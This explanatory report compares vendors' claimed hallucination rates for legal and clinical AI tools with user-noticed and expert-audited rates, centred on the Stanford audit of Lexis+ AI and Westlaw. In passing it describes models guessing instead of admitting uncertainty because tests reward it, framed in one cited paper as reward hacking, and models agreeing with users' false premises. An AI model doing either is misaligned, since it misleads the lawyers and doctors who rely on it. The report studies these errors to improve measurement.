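# Expert audits of AI hallucination rates, compared with vendor claims and what users notice

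## Three different error rates: claimed, noticed and audited

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous collection of writing to estimate how likely a given string of words is. It answers a question by generating a likely reply, a word or so at a time. ChatGPT and its rivals run on such models, and so do products sold to lawyers for legal research and to doctors for writing up consultations. The replies read well, but some are false. The company that sells a product has one figure for how often this happens, its users have an impression of another, and experts who check the answers one by one may arrive at a third.

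Loosely, a "hallucination" is output that looks plausible but contains fabricated or inaccurate information, which is roughly the definition in *New sources of inaccuracy*. Legal research needs a stricter definition, because a legal statement is of little use without its source. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, count an answer as a hallucination if it makes a false statement or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. Suppose a lawyer asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, and the program replies that it does, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*. The reply is true and the case is real, but *Miranda* is about police interrogation, so the reply is a hallucination under this definition. Magesh and colleagues call this type "misgrounded".

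### Where the false statements come from

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Spelling has regularities that a model can learn. Birthdays have none, so the model must have met the particular fact in its training text, preferably more than once. Kalai and colleagues turn this observation into a bound. They imagine using the model to sort statements into valid and invalid, on a pile that is half true statements and half random errors, and they prove that

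error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of invalid ones) − δ

Here δ measures a kind of miscalibration in the model's probabilities, which they argue is small after the first stage of training. The middle term is also small, because each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that sorts right birthdays from wrong ones no better than chance makes mistakes half the time, and the bound then puts its error rate near 100% when it writes birthdays itself. The same analysis gives a more practical estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

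A model could reply "I don't know", and developers train their models further after the first stage, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucinations to the tests used to evaluate models. Most of the standard tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

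This account does not experimentally separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors caused by the reward for guessing, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two explanations: a proof that no computable model can be right on every input, and training on human approval, which favours answers that agree with the person asking. Under any of these explanations, more training text alone will not eliminate the errors.

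### Fetching documents before writing

Legal vendors advertise retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, more than any other remedy for hallucinations. The product searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the language model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from both. Magesh and colleagues liken this to an open-book exam. If someone asks for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model on its own has only what it retained from training, whereas a RAG system looks the case up and gives the model the record.

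Either step, fetching sources or writing the answer, can go wrong, and Magesh and colleagues found examples of both in commercial products. Lexis+ AI, the research assistant of the legal publisher LexisNexis, fetched the wrong source when they asked it about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts while doing something morally wrongful. The source was about moral turpitude, a similar-sounding but unrelated legal term, and the answer relied on it. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a competing product from Thomson Reuters, retrieved the relevant case but misdescribed it. The case was *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute about the online game Second Life, and the answer said the court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created there. In the cited passage, the court was only describing what the defendant, Linden,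 had announced.

Models can also add material that is not in the documents they fetch. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) split the replies of chatbots with web search into single claims and looked for support for each one. The replies mixed material from cited pages, search results that the reply never cited, and the model's own memory. Claims without support in any page were less factual. Links under an answer therefore do not mean that every sentence in it came from the linked pages.

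### One product, three rates

The *claimed rate* is the error rate that a vendor states or implies in its marketing or documents. The *noticed rate* is the share of outputs in which users notice an error. In an expert audit, qualified people check a sample of a system's outputs against the ground truth, meaning the correct answers established independently of the system. The *audited rate* is the share of sampled outputs in which they find an error.

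The three rates can be far apart. Suppose a company advertises that 99% of its legal research assistant's answers cite only real cases. Lawyers ask it 100 questions in the course of their work. A team of experts then checks the same 100 answers against the sources and finds errors in 18.

| Error in the answer | Answers affected | Within the vendor's claim | Noticed by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 1 | 1 | 1 |
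| Real case, wrong year or wrong judge | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Real case, wrong account of what the court decided | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 1 | 4 |

In the example, the claimed rate is 1%, the noticed rate 4% and the audited rate 18%, but nobody has lied. The vendor's statement about citations is accurate, though a customer who takes it as a statement about answers will be badly misled. The users honestly report the errors they noticed, which were 4 of the 18, or about 22%. If only one of them writes to the company, it will have a single complaint for the whole batch.

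The order of the three figures can change. A cautious vendor that counted every kind of error in its own tests might publish a higher rate than its users notice. Users who double-check everything might report a rate close to the experts'. The example still shows that the gaps between the figures depend heavily on which errors the product makes, because some are far easier to see than others.

### Errors a search exposes and errors that take reading

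In June 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. They had used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Anyone with a subscription to a legal database can check in seconds whether a cited case exists by searching for its name or number.

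Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool misstated the holding of *Robers v. United States*, a real Supreme Court decision. According to the tool's answer, *Robers* established that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has thereby had "any part" of its loan money returned. The court held the opposite. Searching for the case confirms only that it exists. To catch the error, a user has to find the holding among the arguments and background in the opinion, understand it, and compare it with the answer. For this reason, Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a plain-language account of the same research, adds that sources that only seem authoritative can lead users to trust the answer too much.

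Citation errors vary in how hard they are to detect. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sort the citation errors in real court filings into five types: an invented case, a case name attached to another case's reference number, a wrong page reference, a wrong quotation, and a real case misrepresented as supporting the point. They planted such errors in excerpts from legal briefs and set AI systems to find them. Four of the five models they tested with search tools found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names. GPT-5, the best at finding planted errors, caught 83.2% of the misrepresented cases but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. A wrong page number is a simple error, but official page numbers for many cases are available only in subscription databases, so the difficulty of finding an error depends partly on which sources the checker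 can open.

Even checking whether a citation exists can give the wrong answer, for the same reason. The test material included 132 correct citations that the free database CourtListener could not find, and one of the weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 65.9% of them as false. A person without a subscription could easily make the same mistake.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. Around 25% of the citations from early models were invented or mismatched, compared with 1.23% for the best release of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues call these figures a conservative lower bound because they leave out real cases that do not support the point being made.

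*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined citations that three language models produced in answers to open research questions in biomedicine. Nearly all of the cited items existed. Of the 4,649 that did, 37.4% fully supported the claim beside them, 46.7% supported it in part, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Language models did this grading, and a second one put the wrong-paper share at 10.6%, so the exact figure is uncertain. A reader who confirmed only that each paper existed would have found almost no problems.

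### Why incident records hold mostly the easy errors

The best-known public record of AI errors is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions from around the world kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, which Charlotin describes as "typically fake citations". He listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, put the count at 2,184 by 10 October.

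An error gets onto that list only if someone notices it and thinks it worth raising, and a judge then writes about it. An invented case is likely to be listed because the opposing lawyers and the judge can look it up and find nothing. The lawyers also have a motive to look. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes how they have learned to claim payment for the time they spend contesting such filings. A misread precedent is less likely to be listed. Lawyers stretched precedents long before they had AI tools, so the other side may rebut the point and the judge may reject it without anyone suspecting a language model. More generally, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the public sees only the instances in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

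Charlotin's database includes misrepresented cases as well as fabricated ones. Its entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresented cases and ten fabricated ones. Charlotin also records that a lawyer who had used Lexis+ AI submitted one fabricated case and two misrepresented ones in *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, from May 2025. Misrepresented cases only occasionally appear without fabricated ones, as in *Matter of Matos* in November 2025, where Charlotin lists three misrepresented cases and a public censure for the lawyer. A plausible guess from this pattern is that a fabricated case often prompts the examination of a filing, which then uncovers the misrepresented ones.

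Outside the courts, even more AI errors probably go unnoticed. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note or a person who reads an AI news summary has no opponent with a financial interest in finding the mistakes, so their complaints can include only errors they noticed themselves. None of these records can be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings or notes went unchallenged.

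### What an expert audit adds

An audit does not depend on user complaints. Experts choose the sample in advance and check every answer in it, including those that satisfied the user. Because they know how many answers they checked, they can calculate an error rate. Magesh and colleagues audited legal research tools that their makers advertised as avoiding hallucinations, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers. They warn that this figure does not estimate the rate in everyday use. An audited rate is specific to its test, and changing any part of the test can change the rate.

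The auditors first have to find out what the vendor was counting when it made its claim. The questions they choose also affect the error rate they measure. In the invented example, routine queries might have produced 8 errors in 100 answers, and queries written to provoke mistakes might have produced 30. Grading can change the result too, because two competent lawyers can disagree about whether a case supports a sentence, and an automated grader makes its own errors. If the vendor operates its own system during the test, the auditors may see something other than what customers get.

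The share of errors that users catch needs a separate measurement, because it requires watching users as well as checking answers. Expert hours are expensive, so samples stay small, and 18 errors in 100 answers is compatible with an underlying rate of about 12% to 27%. Estimating how many errors go unnoticed in ordinary use requires both the audited rate and a figure for how often users catch a mistake.

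## What vendors claim and what their numbers count

The makers of the first AI assistants for lawyers made strong claims about hallucinations but gave almost no figures. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters acquired, wrote in 2023 that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'". Thomson Reuters wrote the same year that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content, and in February 2024 one of its executives told an interviewer that RAG reduced them "to nearly zero". LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations when it opened Lexis+ AI to all its US customers in October 2023, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023). Magesh and colleagues collected these statements and found in mid-2024 that none of the three companies had provided clear evidence for them.

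Casetext at least gave a reason for its claim, saying that CoCounsel could only answer from a database of real cases, statutes and regulations or not answer at all. But a program confined to real cases can still misreport what a court held, as Westlaw's tool did with *Robers*.

### What each company meant by "hallucination"

Thomson Reuters executives used "hallucination" in two ways. In one interview, an executive seemed to mean only invented authorities, such as a nonexistent case or statute. Magesh and colleagues cite that interview for the "nearly zero" remark, so the remark was probably about invented authorities, and in that sense it may well be true. It is compatible with their finding that the product hallucinated in about a third of its answers, because they also counted misread cases. In a December 2023 press release, another executive defined hallucinations more broadly, as "responses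 that sound plausible but are completely false". That definition still excludes answers that are only partly false, such as one with a single false sentence among five true ones.

LexisNexis's promise about Lexis+ AI covers only citations that link to a source document. In a May 2024 blog post, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, company vice president Serena Wellen wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". She explained that Lexis+ AI confirms that the cases it cites are real and links each citation to its source, and that users should check the rare citation that has no link.

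The promise covers only linked citations, and an invented case should usually appear without a link because there is no document to link to. The promise is therefore close to true by construction, and customers learn very little from a vendor keeping it. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also pass.

They found less extreme examples in the product itself. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered *Luther v. Locke*. The case and citation are real, but Judge Wilgarten is fictional, and a Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion. In another answer, the product applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which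 no court had overturned but which described the old test. Both citations are "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's sense, but a lawyer who relied on either answer would be wrong.

Even the narrow promise may not always have held. Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI cited cases "decided" in 2025, though this would break the promise only if those citations had links.

### How the wording softened

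LexisNexis has since dropped the word "hallucination-free" from its blog post. The later version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024), is still dated 3 May 2024 but promises that all linked citations are "verified and reliable". "Reliable" is arguably a bigger promise than "hallucination-free", since a reader could take it to mean that the source supports the answer. The British version, LexisNexis' *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, promises only that "all results have linked legal citations", which doesn't cover accuracy.

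In a 15 May post, LexisNexis (2025) listed ways its product "reduces" the risk of hallucination, but still described the product's citations as real and verifiable. On 5 August, LexisNexis (2025) advised users to trust only linked citations, but also to vet each one before using it in a court filing or client advice. A week later, LexisNexis (2025) conceded that no AI tool can promise perfection and said that every linked citation comes from "a trusted source".

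The 2025 wording is easier to defend. Magesh and colleagues found that the legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, the general-purpose model they used for comparison, so "reduces" has some support. But a company that promises a reduction without stating its size or baseline gives auditors no rate to check.

### Pieces Technologies and the Texas settlement

Pieces Technologies is a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment. In a press release of 9 August 2023, it announced that the software had written more than a million summaries, for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The company guaranteed the rate by contract. Its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said the company was on track for less than one such error in a million summaries.

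The release did not explain what counted as a severe hallucination or who had checked for them. It gave the rate as "<.001" in the opening bullet points and "less than 0.1%" in the text, both of which mean fewer than one error in a thousand. The company later advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. These two figures are also equal, and are a hundred times lower than the 2023 rate. The product may have improved that much, or the change may be a notation error, since the new figure is the old .001 with a percent sign added.

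A million summaries could contain up to 1,000 severe errors at the earlier rate and 10 at the later one. Confirming the later rate would require checking hundreds of thousands of summaries.

On 18 September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending the company their patients' data in real time so that it could write the summaries. Paxton said in his press release that an investigation had found the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" and that they may have deceived hospitals about the accuracy and safety of its products. The allegation fell under the state's law against deceptive trade practices, which allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as The National Law Review notes, but the settlement imposed no penalties.

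The terms, set out in the HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, are mostly about disclosure. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must clearly state what the metric means and how the company calculated it. It must not misrepresent the accuracy of its products, and it must give customers documentation on the type of data and models behind them, their intended uses, their known limitations and risks, and the kinds of misuse that make errors or harm more likely. The agreement runs for five years, although the Attorney General can rescind it after one year if the company asks.

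Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing". It told The HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the press release misrepresented an agreement that never mentions the safety of its products. It said the agreement concerned only how the company reported hallucination rates under its own severity-based risk classification, and that the industry had no common classification for hallucinations in summaries of hospital care.

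Neither The HIPAA Journal nor Fierce Healthcare reports an independently measured rate for the product, so the settlement is weak evidence about how often Pieces' summaries were wrong. It is better evidence that a hospital could not have worked out what the advertised number meant, since the main remedy required the company to explain it.

The company's point about classification is valid, because a vendor that reports only severe errors can get a very low rate from a fairly ordinary product. Abridge, which also sells AI note-taking to hospitals, has published its internal guidelines for judging claims in a note. Reviewers rate how well the transcript supports each claim, from directly supported, through reasonable and questionable inferences, to unmentioned and contradicted. They then grade the severity of each unsupported claim as minimal, moderate or major. A company using such a scheme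 could count every unsupported claim, or only major contradictions, and call either result its hallucination rate.

How finely a study divides its errors matters just as much. Stanford University (2026) reported feedback on 100 hospital discharge summaries drafted with its own AI tool. Hallucinations affected 2% of them, inaccuracies 20% and omissions 25%. Most definitions in legal research would count the inaccuracies as hallucinations, because they are false statements. Between 25 and 47 of the 100 summaries contained at least one of these errors, depending on how much the three groups overlap, but "2% hallucinations" would still be a correct description.

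### From sentences to notes

A hallucination rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), a large evaluation of AI-written medical notes, reports a rate of 1.47% and includes enough detail to recalculate it with a different denominator. The authors all worked for TORTUS, a British company that sells software for writing up medical consultations.

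Researchers gave GPT-4 transcripts of primary care consultations and had it write a note from each. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly varying the instructions to the model, for a total of 450 notes and 12,999 sentences. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A sentence counted as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, even if it was true, such as a correct record of an allergy that nobody mentioned in the consultation. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

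The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences, 84 of them major. Dividing 191 by 12,999 gives the 1.47%. But doctors sign notes, not sentences, and a note had about 29 sentences on average. If every sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, the chance that a whole note was clean would be

(1 − 0.0147)^28.9 ≈ 0.65

so about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination. The same data support several quite different headlines:

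| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 191 ÷ 12,999 | 1.47% |
| Sentences with a major hallucination | 84 ÷ 12,999 | 0.65% |
| Hallucinated sentences per note | 191 ÷ 450 | 0.42 |
| Notes with at least one, if errors are independent | 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^28.9 | about 35% |
| Notes with at least one major hallucination, if errors are independent | 1 − (1 − 0.0065)^28.9 | about 17% |

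The last two rows are estimates, and probably too high, because errors tend to cluster. A transcript that causes one error may cause several, and when errors fall in the same note, fewer notes are affected. Asgari and colleagues do not give the share of notes with an error, but their counts show that errors were concentrated in some experiments. One set of instructions, which told the model to extract a list of facts before writing, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, while another produced 3. Estimating the experiment with 54 hallucinations separately from the rest lowers the overall estimate from 35% to about 31%, and accounting for clustering within each experiment would lower it further.

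Because the rate varied between experiments, the 1.47% figure is an average over good and bad instructions, not the error rate of any product. It also includes one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's, and one in which the model had to repair a note that already contained errors. The transcripts came mainly from mock consultations. A customer would want the rate for the version on sale, used with real patients.

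Omissions need a different denominator from hallucinations because omitted sentences are not in the note. Asgari and colleagues divided 1,712 omissions by the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts and got 3.45%. The doctors found nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, or almost four per note, but the omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate because the transcripts include everything said in the consultation, much of which would never belong in a medical note. The doctors rated only 286 omissions as major, so they judged a typical omission less dangerous than a typical hallucination.

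### A vendor that counts by the note

TORTUS has since published rates per note. *Hardening The Shell*, by its founding engineer, Khalil, describes a system that finds unsupported statements in a finished note and deletes or edits them. The company ran it on real consultations between September and December 2025, without changing the notes that doctors received. About 34% of notes were free of hallucinations before correction and over 86% afterwards.

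The first figure is far below the 65% that the independence calculation gives for Asgari and colleagues' notes. The two are not directly comparable because the consultations, instructions and checking methods all differed. But a reader who knew only the 1.47% figure would hardly expect the same company to find errors in two notes out of three.

Khalil also compared four products on 50 general practice consultations, reporting each product's average number of hallucinations per note and its share of notes with none. Together, these figures allow a rough test of whether hallucinations occur independently. If they fell at random across notes, a product averaging *m* per note would have none in about e^(−*m*) of its notes.

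| Product | Hallucinations per note | Clean notes expected at random | Clean notes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabla | 1.00 | 37% | 36% |
| Heidi | 0.66 | 52% | 66% |
| Tandem | 0.38 | 68% | 74% |
| TORTUS | 0.18 | 84% | 86% |

Three of the products come close to the random pattern. Heidi's errors seem to cluster, although with 50 notes the gap could be partly luck. Clustering therefore does affect the arithmetic, but a vendor cannot count on it to turn a bad per-note rate into a good one.

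A more serious weakness of these rates is that no clinician checked the notes behind them. The company's own automated verifiers flagged the errors, approved the corrections and determined which final notes counted as error-free. The rates before and after correction therefore both omit any error the verifiers cannot detect, and Khalil acknowledges that they do not yet reliably detect some subtler errors. He says the comparison of the four products used consistent detection criteria. If that means the same verifiers, TORTUS compared its competitors' notes with its own using a test that its own notes had already been edited to pass.

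The raw totals are also inconsistent. Khalil reports more than 130,000 consultations with at least one detected hallucination each, but his chart starts from 81,253 hallucinations. In another version of the post, TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell*, the total is 193,410. Khalil's own results also leave unsupported content in about one note in seven, although he says that "no unsupported content makes it into the final note".

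TORTUS calls itself "the safest AVT enterprise supplier on the market" on a page that also presents the Asgari study. AVT, or ambient voice technology, is software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. The Asgari study tested one model and no competing product, so it cannot support a ranking of suppliers.

### What a testable claim has to state

A hallucination rate should come with at least a definition of hallucination and the unit being counted. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for researchers who study AI summaries of medical texts, quotes published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence. Comparing it with a rate per document would make one system look far safer than another, even if both made the same mistakes.

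A vendor also has to describe the questions or documents it used to measure the rate. Mock consultations may be easier than real ones, and a legal tool that does well on famous cases may do badly on a recent split between courts. If the vendor leaves out minor errors, it needs to say where it drew the line and preferably give the total as well. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to draw that line. It adapts FMECA, which engineers use to rank the ways a system can fail by how often each occurs, how much harm it does and how hard it is to detect. Under this scheme, a rare error that doctors easily miss can matter more than a common one they correct at once.

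The vendor should also name the grader, since doctors, company staff and software may reach different totals from the same notes. It also has to give the product version and the test date. Asgari and colleagues specified that they used GPT-4-32k-0613. Magesh and colleagues say their results may not apply to the "second generation" of Lexis+ AI, which LexisNexis released shortly after they finished testing the first.

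A note-taking company could meet all these requirements in a few lines. It might report that in March 2026 version 4.2 of its software produced 500 notes from consecutive consultations at ten surgeries, that two outside doctors compared each note with the recording, and that 6% of the notes contained at least one unsupported statement that could have changed the patient's treatment.

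## How an expert audit works: the Stanford test of legal research tools

In the spring of 2024, five researchers at Stanford University and one at Yale put the same 202 legal questions to AI systems and graded every answer by hand. Magesh and colleagues wanted to know whether legal research tools had solved hallucination, as their makers claimed. They released the audit in May 2024 and revised it in June, and the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2025.

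The Stanford researchers tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI answers only from the company's library of guides and articles on legal practice, and does not search cases and statutes directly. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 with no documents to consult.

### Fixing the questions in advance

The researchers took 20 questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks for language models, and 20 from a course for the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. They wrote or adapted the other 162.

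| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can a private litigant in the Eighth Circuit sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from someone's solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | In what year did the court decide *Riley v. Albany Savings Bank*? |

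The researchers' source for the correct answers depended on the question. The bar exam questions came with an answer key. For questions about points of law on which federal appeals courts disagree, the researchers relied on Bloomberg Law's articles about the disagreements and checked whether later rulings had changed anything. For ten questions about legal doctrines, they used their own knowledge. They also asked those ten questions a second time with an irrelevant legal definition pasted in front, to see whether it would mislead the products. Each of the four systems hallucinated exactly as often with the definition as without it.

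On 22 March 2024 the team publicly registered the questions with the Open Science Foundation, which made it harder to suspect them of trying many questions and keeping the ones that the products got wrong. They had run only one of the questions beforehand, about the undue burden test for abortion restrictions. They later reworded 15 questions, for example to specify the federal courts in Indiana rather than the state courts. Leaving out the reworded questions lowers the hallucination rates of the three legal tools by only one or two percentage points.

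LexisNexis forbids automated access in its terms of service, so the researchers pasted each question into the chat window by hand. They opened a new conversation for each question so that earlier ones wouldn't influence later answers. They queried GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface and told it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. These instructions made its answers easier to compare with those of the legal tools, but they also discouraged answers such as "I don't know" and probably raised its hallucination rate.

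### Grading an answer

Graders first classified each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single false statement made an answer incorrect, even if it did not matter to the question. A true answer that only partly addressed the question counted as correct, and an irrelevant answer counted as a refusal.

If the answer was correct, they then looked at its sources. They called it grounded if the sources supported its key statements, misgrounded if it cited a source that did not support them, and ungrounded if a key statement had no citation. The two judgments together determined the final label:

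| Correctness | Sources | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Not judged | Hallucinated |
| Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Refusal | Not judged | Incomplete |
| Correct | Grounded | Accurate |

Magesh and colleagues published one answer from Ask Practical Law AI about dying declarations, which are statements people make about the cause of their death when they believe they are about to die. The answer was right that such statements are admissible in federal court under Rule 804(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and that lawyers commonly invoke the rule in homicide prosecutions. But it also included the claim that the rule "could theoretically apply to any case" that meets its conditions. The rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases, so a prosecutor in a robbery trial could not use it. This error made the answer incorrect,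 so the graders labeled it "hallucinated" without needing to judge its sources. Without the false claim, the answer would probably have counted as accurate, since it names the right rule.

The grading is also strict about citation format. When a question asked for a citation in the format of *The Bluebook*, the standard American citation manual, a missing court name made the answer incorrect. Excluding all ten of these questions barely changes the results. Westlaw's hallucination rate falls from 32.7% to 32.3%, and Lexis+ AI's rises from 16.8% to 17.2%.

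Three graders divided the answers among themselves. A fourth, who had seen only the written instructions, regraded a random sample of 48 answers and gave the same final label to 41 of them, or 85.4%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.77, which the researchers describe as substantial agreement. The researchers rechecked their hallucination labels when they revised the audit in May, and the results barely changed.

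### What the graders found

| System | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Accurate | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 34 (17%) | 37 (18%) | 131 (65%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 66 (33%) | 51 (25%) | 85 (42%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 34 (17%) | 128 (63%) | 40 (20%) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 87 (43%) | 17 (8%) | 98 (49%) | 47% |

In its May 2024 summary, Stanford HAI put Westlaw's hallucination rate at "more than 34%", slightly above the 66 in 202 (about 33%) reported in the journal version.

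All three legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but for very different reasons. Lexis+ AI answered about two thirds of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer or left out its sources on most of them, and 34 of its 74 complete answers contained a hallucination. A product that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate means little without the share of questions the product answered.

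The type of question also made a large difference. These are the hallucinations in each group:

| Group | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research (80) | 16 (20%) | 27 (34%) | 11 (14%) | 34 (43%) |
| Specific to a place or time (70) | 13 (19%) | 29 (41%) | 18 (26%) | 34 (49%) |
| False premise (22) | 4 (18%) | 5 (23%) | 1 (5%) | 2 (9%) |
| Factual recall (30) | 1 (3%) | 5 (17%) | 4 (13%) | 17 (57%) |

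GPT-4 did worst on factual recall questions, such as who wrote the opinion in an obscure case. The answers are isolated facts, like the birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong, and looking them up helps a great deal. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on only one of the 30 factual recall questions, though it gave no answer or no source for 14 others.

Fetching documents helped much less with questions that required interpretation, and Westlaw's tool did far worse than GPT-4 on one set of 20 questions. These questions, from LegalBench, ask for well-known legal rules, like the fair use factors. GPT-4 hallucinated on one of them and Westlaw's tool on nine. The sample is small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. It is also odd, because Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4. Perhaps the model already knew these rules and the fetched documents gave it more material to misread.

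### Where the errors came from

The legal tools list the documents they fetched for each answer, but not the passages they passed to the language model. The researchers compared the list with the answer and inferred the likely causes of each hallucination. A hallucination could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
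|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong court, wrong statute, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread its sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Finding the right source can take legal reasoning. One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on negligence law. A source can also look relevant but not apply. Lexis+ AI answered a question about certain bankruptcy deadlines by citing a case about deadlines in the tax court.

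The percentages in the table are shares of each tool's own hallucinations, and Westlaw had almost twice as many hallucinations as Lexis+ AI. In numbers of answers, poor searches contributed to about 13 of Westlaw's hallucinations and 16 of Lexis+ AI's, and inapplicable sources contributed to about 15 and 13. Reasoning errors contributed to about 40 of Westlaw's and only 10 of Lexis+ AI's. The two tools therefore had trouble with their sources about equally often, and nearly all of the difference between them came from errors in reasoning about those sources.

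Westlaw's tool also had a flaw that made some errors harder to check. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly found answers that gave a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool generated the statement first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw marks with a red flag as no longer good law. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers from bad precedents also removed the citations that would have alerted them to the error.

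### How much does answer length explain?

Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A longer answer usually contains more claims, so it is more likely to include at least one error. The researchers offer this as one reason for Westlaw's high hallucination rate.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much it matters. Leaving out incomplete answers, 21% of those from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination. If the product had made errors at the same rate per word but written 350 words instead of 219, the share would have been

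1 − (1 − 0.21)^(350/219) ≈ 0.31

Westlaw's actual share was 44%, so length explains a little under half of the gap between the two. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that every word is equally likely to contain one, and neither assumption is quite true. Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers and still hallucinated in 46% of its complete ones, which is a more direct reason to doubt that length explains most of the differences.

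Lawyers who have to check the answers bear another cost of length, because every additional claim and citation needs verifying.

### The product that Thomson Reuters withheld

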